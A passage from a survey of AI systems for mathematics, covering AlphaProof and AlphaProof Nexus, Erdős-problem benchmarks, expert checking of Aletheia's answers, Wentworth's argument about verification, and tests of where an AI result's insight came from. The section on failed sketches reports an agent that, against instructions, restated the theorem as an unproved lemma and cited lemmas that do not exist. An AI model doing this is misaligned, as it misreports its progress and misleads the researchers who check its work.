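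At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% of those in algebra, but only 20% of those in combinatorics. It had solved 11% of the combinatorics problems with two chip-minutes, so 360,000 times as much compute did not double the score. The training data may be part of the reason. In a test on Olympiad problems, the translator got 81% right in algebra but only a third right in combinatorics, so AlphaProof probably practised on fewer sound combinatorics statements.

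### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 the team tested the system on that year's Olympiad problems. They had frozen its main training and settings before the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though they had not managed to translate Problem 5 by the end of the first day.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for instance a description of all numbers with some property. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 500 candidate answers, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest problem.

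AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of training on variants of each. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, and the medal comparison doesn't account for this large difference in time or for the help with translation.

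The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions and gave all four full points. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) quotes Gowers calling one non-obvious construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". This is the company's own announcement, but as a judge Gowers had no need to be generous.

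### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

Contest problems have known solutions that use a fairly stable set of ideas. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which targets open problems instead and relies mainly on a general language model.

The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits a Lean file that contains the theorem and a partial proof. Lean's placeholder "sorry" closes any goal without proving it, so the model can write a sketch, meaning a proof whose outline Lean has checked but which still has gaps. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns any error message to the model. The basic version runs many independent copies of this loop in parallel. The full version keeps the sketches in a shared population, as in AlphaEvolve, and lets the model send gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.

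Each sketch in that population needs a score, but Lean can't score an unfinished proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank seven sketches at a time by how clear, plausible and original they were, then converted the rankings into ratings like those used in chess. A language-model judge is easy to fool, but here its rankings only determine which sketches to work on next. The final test of a proof is still Lean, just as the final test for the touching cylinders is an exact check.

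The agent settled Erdős problem 125, which had been open since 1996. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. It asks whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers as one counts upwards. Gaps appear where a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. Below those powers, the largest numbers of the two kinds are 121 and 85, which add up to 206, so no sum falls between 207 and 242. The agent's proof repeatedly uses such near-coincidences to show that the answer is no.

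In a published example of the agent's work on this problem, AlphaProof closed the easy gaps in the proof but failed on the main one. The language model then split the main gap into lemmas, including one about finding nearly equal powers and one about the gaps there, and AlphaProof proved everything that remained. The split made each piece short enough to find by search.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and solved nine, two of which concern a question from 1970. The nine belong to seven numbered problems, and one is a more general variant that Erdős never posed, so "nine Erdős problems" slightly overstates the result. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A model had translated the 492 conjectures into Lean, and the agent first had to prove that each sequence's definition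 gave the right first few terms. People then checked that the 44 were correctly stated and not already proved.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $12,000 for each of the nine solved problems. The true figure could be higher, because an unsuccessful search ran for up to 3,000 sessions with the model before it stopped.

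#### How much AlphaProof itself contributed

Afterwards, the team ran simpler versions on the nine solved problems. The basic version, with neither AlphaProof nor a shared population, solved all nine. Compared with the basic version, the full version cost between a half and a fifth as much on two problems, including problem 125, but about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any.

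AlphaProof ran only in its low-compute search mode, without the training on variants that it had needed at the Olympiad, so the test shows little about its full strength. The test also used only the nine problems that the full version could solve. The basic version might have solved some of the other 344, but nobody tested it on them.

Even so, the result is surprising given the approach behind AlphaProof. The team chose the full version because simple loops did badly on contest problems when they planned the project. Within months, a better general model made much of the special machinery optional. GPT-6 Astra, which did best on Adamczewski and Bloom's formal conjectures, is also a general model.

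Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated sketches for a sample of problems the agent had failed to solve. Despite instructions not to, the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then left that lemma unproved. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results but that did not exist. A sketch with one gap left can therefore look nearly finished when it is no closer to a proof than an empty file. Step estimates and a judge's rankings are not yet reliable ways to distinguish such sketches from ones that are nearly finished.

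### What mathematicians found

Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University was the first research mathematician to work with AlphaProof Nexus. He and other collaborators report that the agent's attempts improved their understanding of a problem even when it failed to prove the claim. Because Lean had checked the outline of a sketch, they could concentrate on the gaps. Bérczi is a co-author of the paper, so his account isn't independent, but some of the cases are specific enough to judge.

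One example concerns a method for optimisation problems that require minimising one quantity while maximising another. The researchers chose the goal, which was to prove that the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. They let the agent change the schedule of step sizes as well as the proof, so it could search for the theorem and the proof together. It found a new schedule for which the faster rate holds.

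Another is problem 57 on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. It asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent settled a version for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements. The team stated that claim in Lean, and the agent proved it. The search had narrowed a question about all groups to a finite calculation, which made the proof much easier to find.

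In algebraic geometry the agent solved two of four open problems, one of them about 15 years old. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that most successes came in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed and tasks often divide into manageable subgoals, but that the agent still cannot solve most Erdős problems. Combinatorics was AlphaProof's weakest subject in contests but is now among the strongest, which again suggests that much of the agent's success came from the general model.

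### Proofs in prose

General models also write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where no kernel checks them. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that many recent advances came from such models without special mathematical training, and that the models still mostly reuse techniques from the literature.

First Proof, the project with thirty referees described earlier, is a demanding test of this. Its first round used ten lemmas from papers that the organisers had written but not released. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's ten proofs appeared to be correct. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in the second batch. The two batches had different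 problems, so comparing the scores doesn't measure progress. Stronger models have come out since June.

Wrong prose proofs are a problem because they look right. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician writes that models tend to be correct on standard topics but subtly wrong at the cutting edge. Every model she asked made the same mistake about a kind of infinite-dimensional category, so asking more models wouldn't have exposed the error.

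This process can produce good results, but people have to do the work of checking them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a proof found by AI that a group including Noga Alon and Gowers checked and simplified. Gowers judged it good enough for the strongest journals, but few proofs will get such expert readers.

Alternatively, a general model can find the argument and a Lean prover can write it out formally. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, producing 302 lemmas and theorems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. An agent built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, had found the argument for the main case of one of the theorems on its own. LeanMarathon started from the finished paper and a separate file of target statements, so it only had to fill in the details, which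 is a much easier search than finding the argument.

A formal proof can also differ from the argument people think they are checking. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Harmonic's prover Aristotle wrote in Lean. After Lean accepted the proof, the researchers noticed a gap in the draft. The draft relied on a map never sending two inputs to the same output, but the map sometimes did. The researchers had to translate the Lean proof back into prose to understand how it could be correct. Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with one that worked, and the published paper uses Aristotle's map.

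### The Kakeya sets

Georgiev and colleagues combined all three kinds of system on the Kakeya sets described earlier. AlphaEvolve's verifier could test the three-dimensional rule only for particular primes, so it could not prove the formula for the size of the sets, which covers infinitely many primes. Deep Think proved that the construction works and has that size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, where the kernel checked it.

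Each system's task suited its verifier. AlphaEvolve could improve its rule gradually because smaller sets scored better. Deep Think had a definite statement to prove rather than a vague search for small sets. AlphaProof had a written argument to follow, which supplied the intermediate goals it would otherwise have had to find. The researchers passed each stage's result to the next and decided which construction deserved a proof.

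Deep Think also produced a proof for AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction, but the attempt to formalise it with AlphaProof failed. The researchers checked the proof by hand instead, so confidence in the four-dimensional result depends on that check.

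## Telling whether a problem suits the method

In the Kakeya work, people split the problem into parts and gave each part a verifier that suited it. Most problems haven't been prepared this way, so a practitioner should find out how much preparation a problem needs before paying for samples. Answering four questions is enough to decide most cases.

1. Can a program check a whole candidate? If not, look for a version of the problem whose answer a program can check, such as a counterexample or a formal statement in Lean. If there is none, experts have to do the checking, and their time limits the size of the search.

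2. Do near misses score higher than candidates that are far off? If so, feed the scores back into the search. If not, make independent attempts, or look for easier variants that can earn partial credit.

3. Does a pilot run produce any success, or at least rising scores? If so, work out the budget from the pass rate. If not, change the generator or the form of the candidates before buying more samples.

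4. Does a solution fit in a form that the generator can write? A model can have the right idea and still fail because the required form is too long or too laborious.

The questions don't have to be answered in strict order. People often return to the fourth after a failed pilot, because a shorter form may be the easiest way to raise the pass probability.

### Problems that a program can check

Requiring an automatic check rules out most of research mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Wang and colleagues built HorizonMath from three kinds of problem whose answers can be tested. The answer is an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, an object that beats a published record, or an object that nobody has found before. Six new solutions have passed these checks,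 three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sometimes a general question has a checkable answer in one direction. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Proving this takes a general argument, but a single counterexample can refute it. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. A computer can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

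If the object being searched for doesn't exist, every attempt will fail, but the failures won't prove that it doesn't exist. Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has 50 problems with a custom verifier for each, and Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of them have no solution of the required form. Lean avoids this difficulty because it can check a disproof as well as a proof, though a few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from its axioms.

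Whether a search looks for an object or a proof can change what it is able to find. Erdős problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For the powers of two the fraction is one half, and the best known construction had lowered it to 0.22002. AlphaEvolve would be a natural tool for finding better sets, because the search would have a graded score. But each set would lower the fraction only a little, and answering Erdős's question with a "no" requires sets that get below every fixed positive fraction. GPT-6 Astra proved in Lean that such sets exist.

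### An exact check with no partial credit

That disproof came from FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 conjectures of which Astra settled two within the $300 budget and five over all attempts. Bloom chose the problems that looked hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open on his website in August 2026, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before then.

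The problems suit a study of the second question because the agent has no score showing which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. The table shows the five conjectures that Astra settled, using all of Epoch's attempts.

| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
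| 74 | A graph can need infinitely many colours even if its finite parts are extremely close to two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The pairwise sums of n numbers always involve far more than log n different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent of some pattern-avoiding graph problem | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

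In the benchmark run, which gave each conjecture one attempt, a solution cost about $10,000 on average, because 66 of the 68 attempts failed. The successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the more than $220,000 that Epoch spent on all attempts. The failed attempts in the benchmark run actually spent $545 to $572 each, because Epoch's software had priced Astra at another model's rates, so they were not close calls on budget. The same mistake let the disproof of problem 1 finish at $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

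Astra solved two of the conjectures on every attempt, so massive sampling could not improve the result. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures. If its average chance of success per attempt had been 1.7%, 172 failures would have happened only about 5% of the time, so the true average is probably lower. At $1,000 an attempt, close to Epoch's average, each further success would cost nearly $60,000 or more. Repeated sampling helped on Problems 548 and 571, where a second or third attempt succeeded.

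By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's list of solved conjectures had grown to 17, many of them from a single OpenAI release. The probability that an attempt passes depends on both the problem and the generator, and the generator had changed within two months. A failed pilot is therefore a poor reason to discard an exact verifier. Keeping the Lean statement and trying again with the next model costs almost nothing, whereas buying a thousand more attempts from the old one would probably have been a waste.

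### Pilots on solved problems

When no attempt at the real problem passes, a practitioner can run the pilot on similar problems that people have recently solved. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) show in *OpenFrontiers* how easily such a pilot misleads. They wrote Lean statements for 110 research questions solved in 2026 and 90 that are still open, then gave seven agents 50 of these questions, 40 of them already solved.

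With no outside material, the agents solved between zero and seven of the 40 problems, mostly the same three, which have short constructions. With access to the web, the best agent solved 27, but nearly always after downloading the published solution. An agent's pass rate on solved problems can therefore largely reflect its ability to search the web and provide almost no evidence about p on an open problem.

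Cutting off the web isn't quite enough. For 55 of the 110 solved questions, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and Yao and colleagues exclude such a question when they test a model related to the one that solved it. They also found that agents tended to give up well before the time limit on problems that were too hard. So a pilot with no successes may partly reflect how soon the generator gives up, which a different prompt or loop could change.

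### Solutions that are too long to write

Problem 90 on Bloom's list, the unit distance conjecture, shows how much work it can take to put a proof in the form a verifier requires. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 with an 18-page argument in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Epoch AI, a later project to write the result in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof uses a deep theorem that the prose version could cite but Lean's library lacked.

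A search that accepted only Lean proofs would probably have missed this result at any reasonable budget, so low scores on FrontierMath Erdős may understate how many of the problems a model could solve in prose. Epoch gave its agents 476,000 mathematics papers to read offline and let them hand work to sub-agents, but neither addition had raised the success rate over a basic agent in an earlier test on conjectures about number sequences.

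The usual workaround is to let the model search in prose and formalise only the arguments that look right. This raises the pass probability but makes the check much worse, so experts are needed again.

### What happens when experts do the checking

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which reports the project on 700 Erdős problems described earlier, gives the best account of the drawbacks of that. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on every problem that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia includes a language-model verifier that checks the agent's proofs, and people graded only the proofs that passed.

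| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier marked as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The verifier removed about 70% of the answers, but 137 of the 200 remaining answers that people could mark were fundamentally flawed. If none of the answers it rejected was right, it accepted about 22% of the wrong ones, though that figure is a guess because reading the rejected answers was impractical. A false-positive rate that high would be unworkable in a search with millions of samples. It was workable here because there was only one answer per problem and a team of mathematicians checked the answers the verifier accepted.

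In the middle of the funnel were 50 correct answers to the wrong question. Some of these misreadings came from errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers, but most came from ambiguous terms. "Convolution", for instance, can mean two different operations, and Aletheia had not been given the website's conventions. Including them in the prompt is an obvious fix.

After the eight days of generation, mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant area quickly cut the list of 212 answers to 27 serious candidates. Specialists then checked these and asked outside experts whether they were new. The paper credits 18 authors with mathematical contributions. If reading each of the 212 answers took two hours, the total would be 424 hours, or 106 for every result that seems to be new. Graders also sometimes disagreed about whether a solution was acceptable. Five mathematicians read the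 first solution to problem 1051, and four accepted it, but the fifth thought one step was too loosely argued. They never agreed, and the team published a solution from another run instead.

The slowest step was finding out whether someone had already solved the problem, which a Lean check can't detect. The team once counted nine new results, but the count fell as experts, and later the public, found earlier solutions. *From Solvers to Research* still reports five, from an earlier version of the paper. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was close to an exercise from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad.

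Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four new results would be worth a research paper alone, and that such problems were still open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly reports that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős solutions of January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. That judgement does not fit the best results since then. Bloom had criticised earlier claims about AI and Erdős problems for the same reason, but he and Adamczewski describe the solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183, all famous in their fields, as a watershed.

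Literature search suits generate-and-test better than proof search in prose does, because each candidate is a reference that a mathematician can open and check. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the Erdős problems website had not marked as solved, and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. Five of Aletheia's 13 successes were also existing solutions found in the literature. Running such a search first takes little effort and can save experts from checking a new solution to a problem that somebody solved decades ago.

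### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which makes the checking problem much larger. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Two of the best-known results, one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure.

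The ratio of 372 families to 4,000 problems, about 9%, isn't a success rate, partly because the families need not match the problems one to one. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough and did not publish its prompts. Still, OpenAI said how many attempts it made, which most earlier announcements did not. Terence Tao had complained in a lecture that companies announce successes and not failures.

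Many of the proofs come with a Lean version, and OpenAI says it will add more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. When a proof has a Lean version, a mathematician mainly has to check the formal statement. The other proofs need referees. If every manuscript got two or three referees, as in First Proof, the release would require between 1,400 and 2,200 reports, so the Lean versions save a lot of work.

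OpenAI concedes that some of the unformalised results may contain errors. To estimate how many, people could record whether each prose proof they formalise was right as written, needed a repair, or failed, and apply those rates to the rest. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, since people tend to formalise short, clean arguments first. Until somebody makes such an estimate, it would be unwise to trust an unformalised claim, such as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, as much as a result with a Lean proof. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

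### Wentworth's argument about verification

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that checking an answer is not, in general, easier than finding one, though many people who expect this method to spread believe it is. The intuition comes from thinking about NP, a class that includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. These problems are therefore not evidence about problems outside the class.

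Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But deciding whether someone else's program will stop can be extremely hard, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do it for every program. Similarly, a powerful AI could produce a plan or a piece of code more easily than people could establish that it is safe.

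In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that much of his disagreement with Christiano is about whether solutions are easy to verify in a fairly strong sense. He thinks that if they are, delegating work to AI is viable in some deep and general way, and a great deal of optimism follows. He points to ordinary items in his house that people buy without being able to tell whether they are any good, because buyers can't check all the properties that matter.

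One reply is that the person checking can refuse hard cases. Suppose someone asks for a program that stops and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They should ask for another program. A verifier that refuses hard cases rejects many correct candidates, but this only means drawing more samples as long as some correct candidates are easy to check. Refusing hard cases works well when the task is to find a program that stops, but it fails where every good candidate is hard to check, and it doesn't help with flaws that nobody knows to look for.

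Other defenders say that Wentworth is attacking a stronger claim than the one they need. He argues against "verification is easy", but they need only "verification is easier than generation". A refrigerator may have flaws that its owner never notices, but this counts against buying refrigerators only if designing a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. A further reply is that if a buyer could write down a formula that scored any refrigerator, a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the best, but nobody can write the formula. This reply is about computational complexity, but in practice it supports Wentworth, because the sampling method requires such a formula.

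In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defends the weaker claim by giving the checker help. He concedes that people will struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a model, because they are bad at finding subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been.

Software security includes problems that suit the method and problems that don't. Wei's example of something that takes years to build and moments to check is a website like Instagram. A visitor can quickly check whether its pages load, but not whether it leaks passwords. Searching for security holes suits massive sampling very well, because a working attack proves that a hole exists. Leike's assistant fits here. A claim that the code has no holes is much harder to check, because it covers every possible attack. If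 a program has 20 holes and reviewers independently find each with 90% probability, they find them all only about 12% of the time, and an attacker needs just one. A formal proof could establish that the code is secure, but someone has to write down what "secure" means, which can take as much work as writing the program. A skilled attacker would then look for weaknesses in the proof's assumptions.

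Wentworth has the much stronger case on research agendas. A model can write a hundred agendas in an afternoon, but it may take ten years to learn whether any of them was worth following. Suppose that one in a hundred is excellent, and that an experienced reader approves 80% of the excellent ones and 10% of the rest. Then only about 7% of the approved agendas are excellent, and sampling more agendas doesn't change that share. Defenders can fairly answer that the reader's own agenda would be just as unproven. That justifies using a model for ideas, but not sampling a million agendas and trusting the one with the highest score, because the search would mostly find whatever impresses the reader.

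Physical experiments are reliable but expensive. Writing down the recipe for a new alloy takes seconds, while making and testing it may take days. If one recipe in 1,000 works and a test costs $10,000, a success costs $10 million on average. Here checking is far harder than proposing, as Wentworth would expect, but someone who invented the alloy without AI would need to run the same test, so delegating the proposals loses nothing. A rough simulator can lower the cost. If it passes 90% of the good recipes and 1% of the bad ones, a success takes about 12 laboratory tests on average, or around $120,000. This saving depends on the search not favouring recipes that the simulator misjudges.

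### Definitions, questions and theories

Solving a stated problem is only part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder for him than proving them.

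A language model can easily write a definition or a question, and Lean can check that a definition is well formed, but there is no such test of whether it is any good. Lean would accept a definition of "numbers whose third digit is 7" as readily as the definition of a group, which organises a large part of algebra. Theories are even harder to test, because a theory may introduce the very terms in which people later state its successes. Theories do produce formulas that a program can test, and the method can be used on these sooner. Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula for certain interactions of gluons, the particles that bind quarks, and that physicists then verified it. The theory that gives this formula its meaning already existed.

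One optimistic view is that solving hard problems this way will also produce new ideas. Bloom chose problems that had resisted experts for decades, and he and Adamczewski expect that a solution to one of them would very likely contain important new ideas. They admit that a small change to known methods may also solve a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell whether a solution contains new ideas. Repeated sampling may help the experts a little. For example, Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three different arguments, so a reader can choose the one that explains the most.

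The solution to problem 1 shows how much work the method can leave for people. Astra's proof builds a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which he found more natural. Both versions prove the theorem, so checking them in Lean can't show which is better. If mathematicians end up using the lattice version to solve other problems, the most useful idea will have come from a person reading the output of a search.

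One could try to build the missing verifier for definitions. A good definition tends to make many proofs shorter, so a program could add a candidate definition to Lean's library, have a prover rewrite a thousand known proofs, and score the definition by the total length saved. This takes little enough compute to run at scale and gives partial credit. But it would also reward dull abbreviations for common phrases, and it would miss the value of a definition whose uses all lie in theorems that nobody has stated. Questions are harder to score. A program can reject questions that are already answered or trivially easy, but a question that no prover can settle may be deep or merely awkward. Litt describes his research as trying to find the most basic situation in which "our understanding fails", and a verifier for that would need some measure of what mathematicians understand.

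## Finding out where the insight in a result came from

Bloom's lattice version of Astra's proof is an easy case because the idea he added is clear. Usually the insight comes from a mix of what the generator learned in training, the formulation and hints people gave it, and sampling. To estimate how much each contributes, one can change it while keeping the others fixed and measure how much worse the search does.

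| Possible source | Test | Sign that it mattered | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's training | Swap in a weaker or random generator | The search stalls or needs far more samples | The generator may have remembered the answer |
| The people who framed the problem | Remove the hints, the starting code or the special formulation | The search stops short of the result | A hint may help only one system |
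| Sampling | Use a tenth of the budget, or ten times as much | The result depends on the budget | A rising score may come from exploiting the verifier |

How much each source contributes depends on which others are already in place, so testing each source once isn't quite enough. Suppose a weak generator solves a problem once in 10⁹ tries, or once in 10⁶ with a hint. A strong generator solves it once in 10⁷ tries, or once in 1,000 with the hint. Together, the hint and the strong generator save six factors of ten. The hint saves three of them if added first and four if added after the strong generator. Averaging the two orders gives the hint 3.5 factors of ten and the generator 2.5. Sampling supplies the remaining three, which are the 1,000 tries still needed.

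With a budget of 10,000 samples, this team would almost certainly have failed if it had lacked either the hint or the strong generator. Showing that one of them was necessary therefore doesn't show that it deserves all the credit. In practice, a team can seldom measure all four success rates, and a run with no successes gives only an upper bound on the rate.

### Swapping the generator

Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the language model in FunSearch with a program that edited code at random. It inserted a line that applied a random operation, such as a remainder or a square root, to existing variables or random constants. It also deleted each operation 10% of the time and sometimes altered the others. They tested it on the same search for the symmetric I(15,10) that they had used to compare versions of FunSearch.

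Two of the five runs with the language model Codey had found the full set of 3,003 strings after about two million programs. The random editor never found it, even after more than 50 million programs, and its runs levelled off at least 240 strings short.

Across five runs of 2.5 million programs each, Codey produced about one success per six million programs. If one treats programs as independent, which is crude, the 50 million failures in the random runs rule out success rates above roughly one in 17 million. These counts alone therefore show only that random search needs at least about three times as many programs per success as Codey. The true ratio is probably much larger, because the random runs had stopped improving.

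The random editor also had unfair help, because the researchers tuned it so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even so, they kept finding missing operations that they had to add by hand. The language model was useful partly because it removed the need for this manual work on every new problem.

Even so, they write that the random results "exceeded our expectations", and they credit the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. A good deal of FunSearch's performance therefore came from the set-up people had built. The 92% doesn't measure the set-up's share of the credit, though, since the last 240 strings may be far harder to get than all the others.

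In this experiment, a random program generator of the kind used in the 1990s did worse than FunSearch on I(15,10). One reader of Gary Marcus's *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery* had expected it to do as well. The reader compared FunSearch to the fable of stone soup, in which the other ingredients make the soup, and was right that the other parts of the system mattered. Marcus points out that people had to write problem-specific code for each problem.

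The language model probably contributed general knowledge of code, such as which changes to a short function are likely to make sense, rather than knowledge of cap sets. Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, stresses that FunSearch gives the model no information about what problem it is working on or what the rest of the program does. General knowledge of code still counts as insight under the definition in terms of trials, although few people would call it that.

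Swapping one language model for another gives less uniform results, as the earlier comparison of cheap and expensive models in AlphaEvolve showed. People therefore have to measure the value of a better generator for each problem.

### When the generator may have remembered the answer

A generator can succeed quickly because its training data contained the answer. Comparing how many samples different generators need doesn't reveal this, since a model that has memorized more also needs fewer samples. No text contained a 512-point cap before FunSearch found one, and Davis quotes DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli as saying "It's not in the training data". FunSearch therefore couldn't have copied the whole answer, but it could have copied methods or parts that lead to it.

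Georgiev and colleagues saw clear cases of recall when they tried AlphaEvolve on problems with known solutions. One involved the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits how large a function's Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) can be compared with the function. A bell curve reaches this limit. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve immediately or within two rounds, whereas an ordinary optimiser would have gradually approached a step-shaped approximation. The researchers conclude that the language model recognised the formula in the scoring code.

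On the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which concerns averages of a function over intervals, the model didn't seem to connect the score with the literature. The right answer is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve's search reached 1.5080. Its attempt at a general rule reached only 1.5, and hints from a published construction raised that to about 1.533. The contrast suggests that the first result came largely from recognition. But the first problem is also easier, because a bell curve is a natural first guess, while the natural guesses for the Hardy–Littlewood problem are wrong.

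A more careful test disguises the problem. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x for large x. An older, elementary method proves only that the number is at least some fraction of x/log x, and Sylvester raised that fraction to 0.9926. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to maximise this fraction, telling it only that the hidden score had something to do with number theory. It still built functions from the Möbius function, a standard tool whose value depends on a number's prime factors, and it reached 0.938. AlphaEvolve therefore recalled the right tool despite the disguise, which may still have kept it from recalling the best answer.

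Training cutoff dates can also help rule out memorisation. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended in January 2025, several months before DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's records. The models therefore could not have memorised the records that the simple methods matched. This check works only for recent results, and it can't rule out that older papers contained most of the idea, as may have happened with the four-dimensional Kakeya sets.

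### Removing the hints

A generator may not use a method even if the method was in its training data. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, 0, 1, 4 and 6 give every difference from 1 to 6. Mathematicians score a basis by the square of its size divided by n, which is 16/6 or about 2.67 here, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from 128 numbers that cover everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it until Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known construction, after which it reached 2.6390. Singer's construction was very likely in the language model's training data, but it took a person to see that it was worth trying.

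The Nikodym experiment is more surprising because the hint contained no method. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is a small set, so a good construction leaves out many points. On a two-dimensional grid with q points along each side, where q is the square of a prime, published constructions leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q. If q is 10,201, the published constructions leave out about 1,030,000 points and AlphaEvolve's leaves out about 94,000, up to a constant factor.

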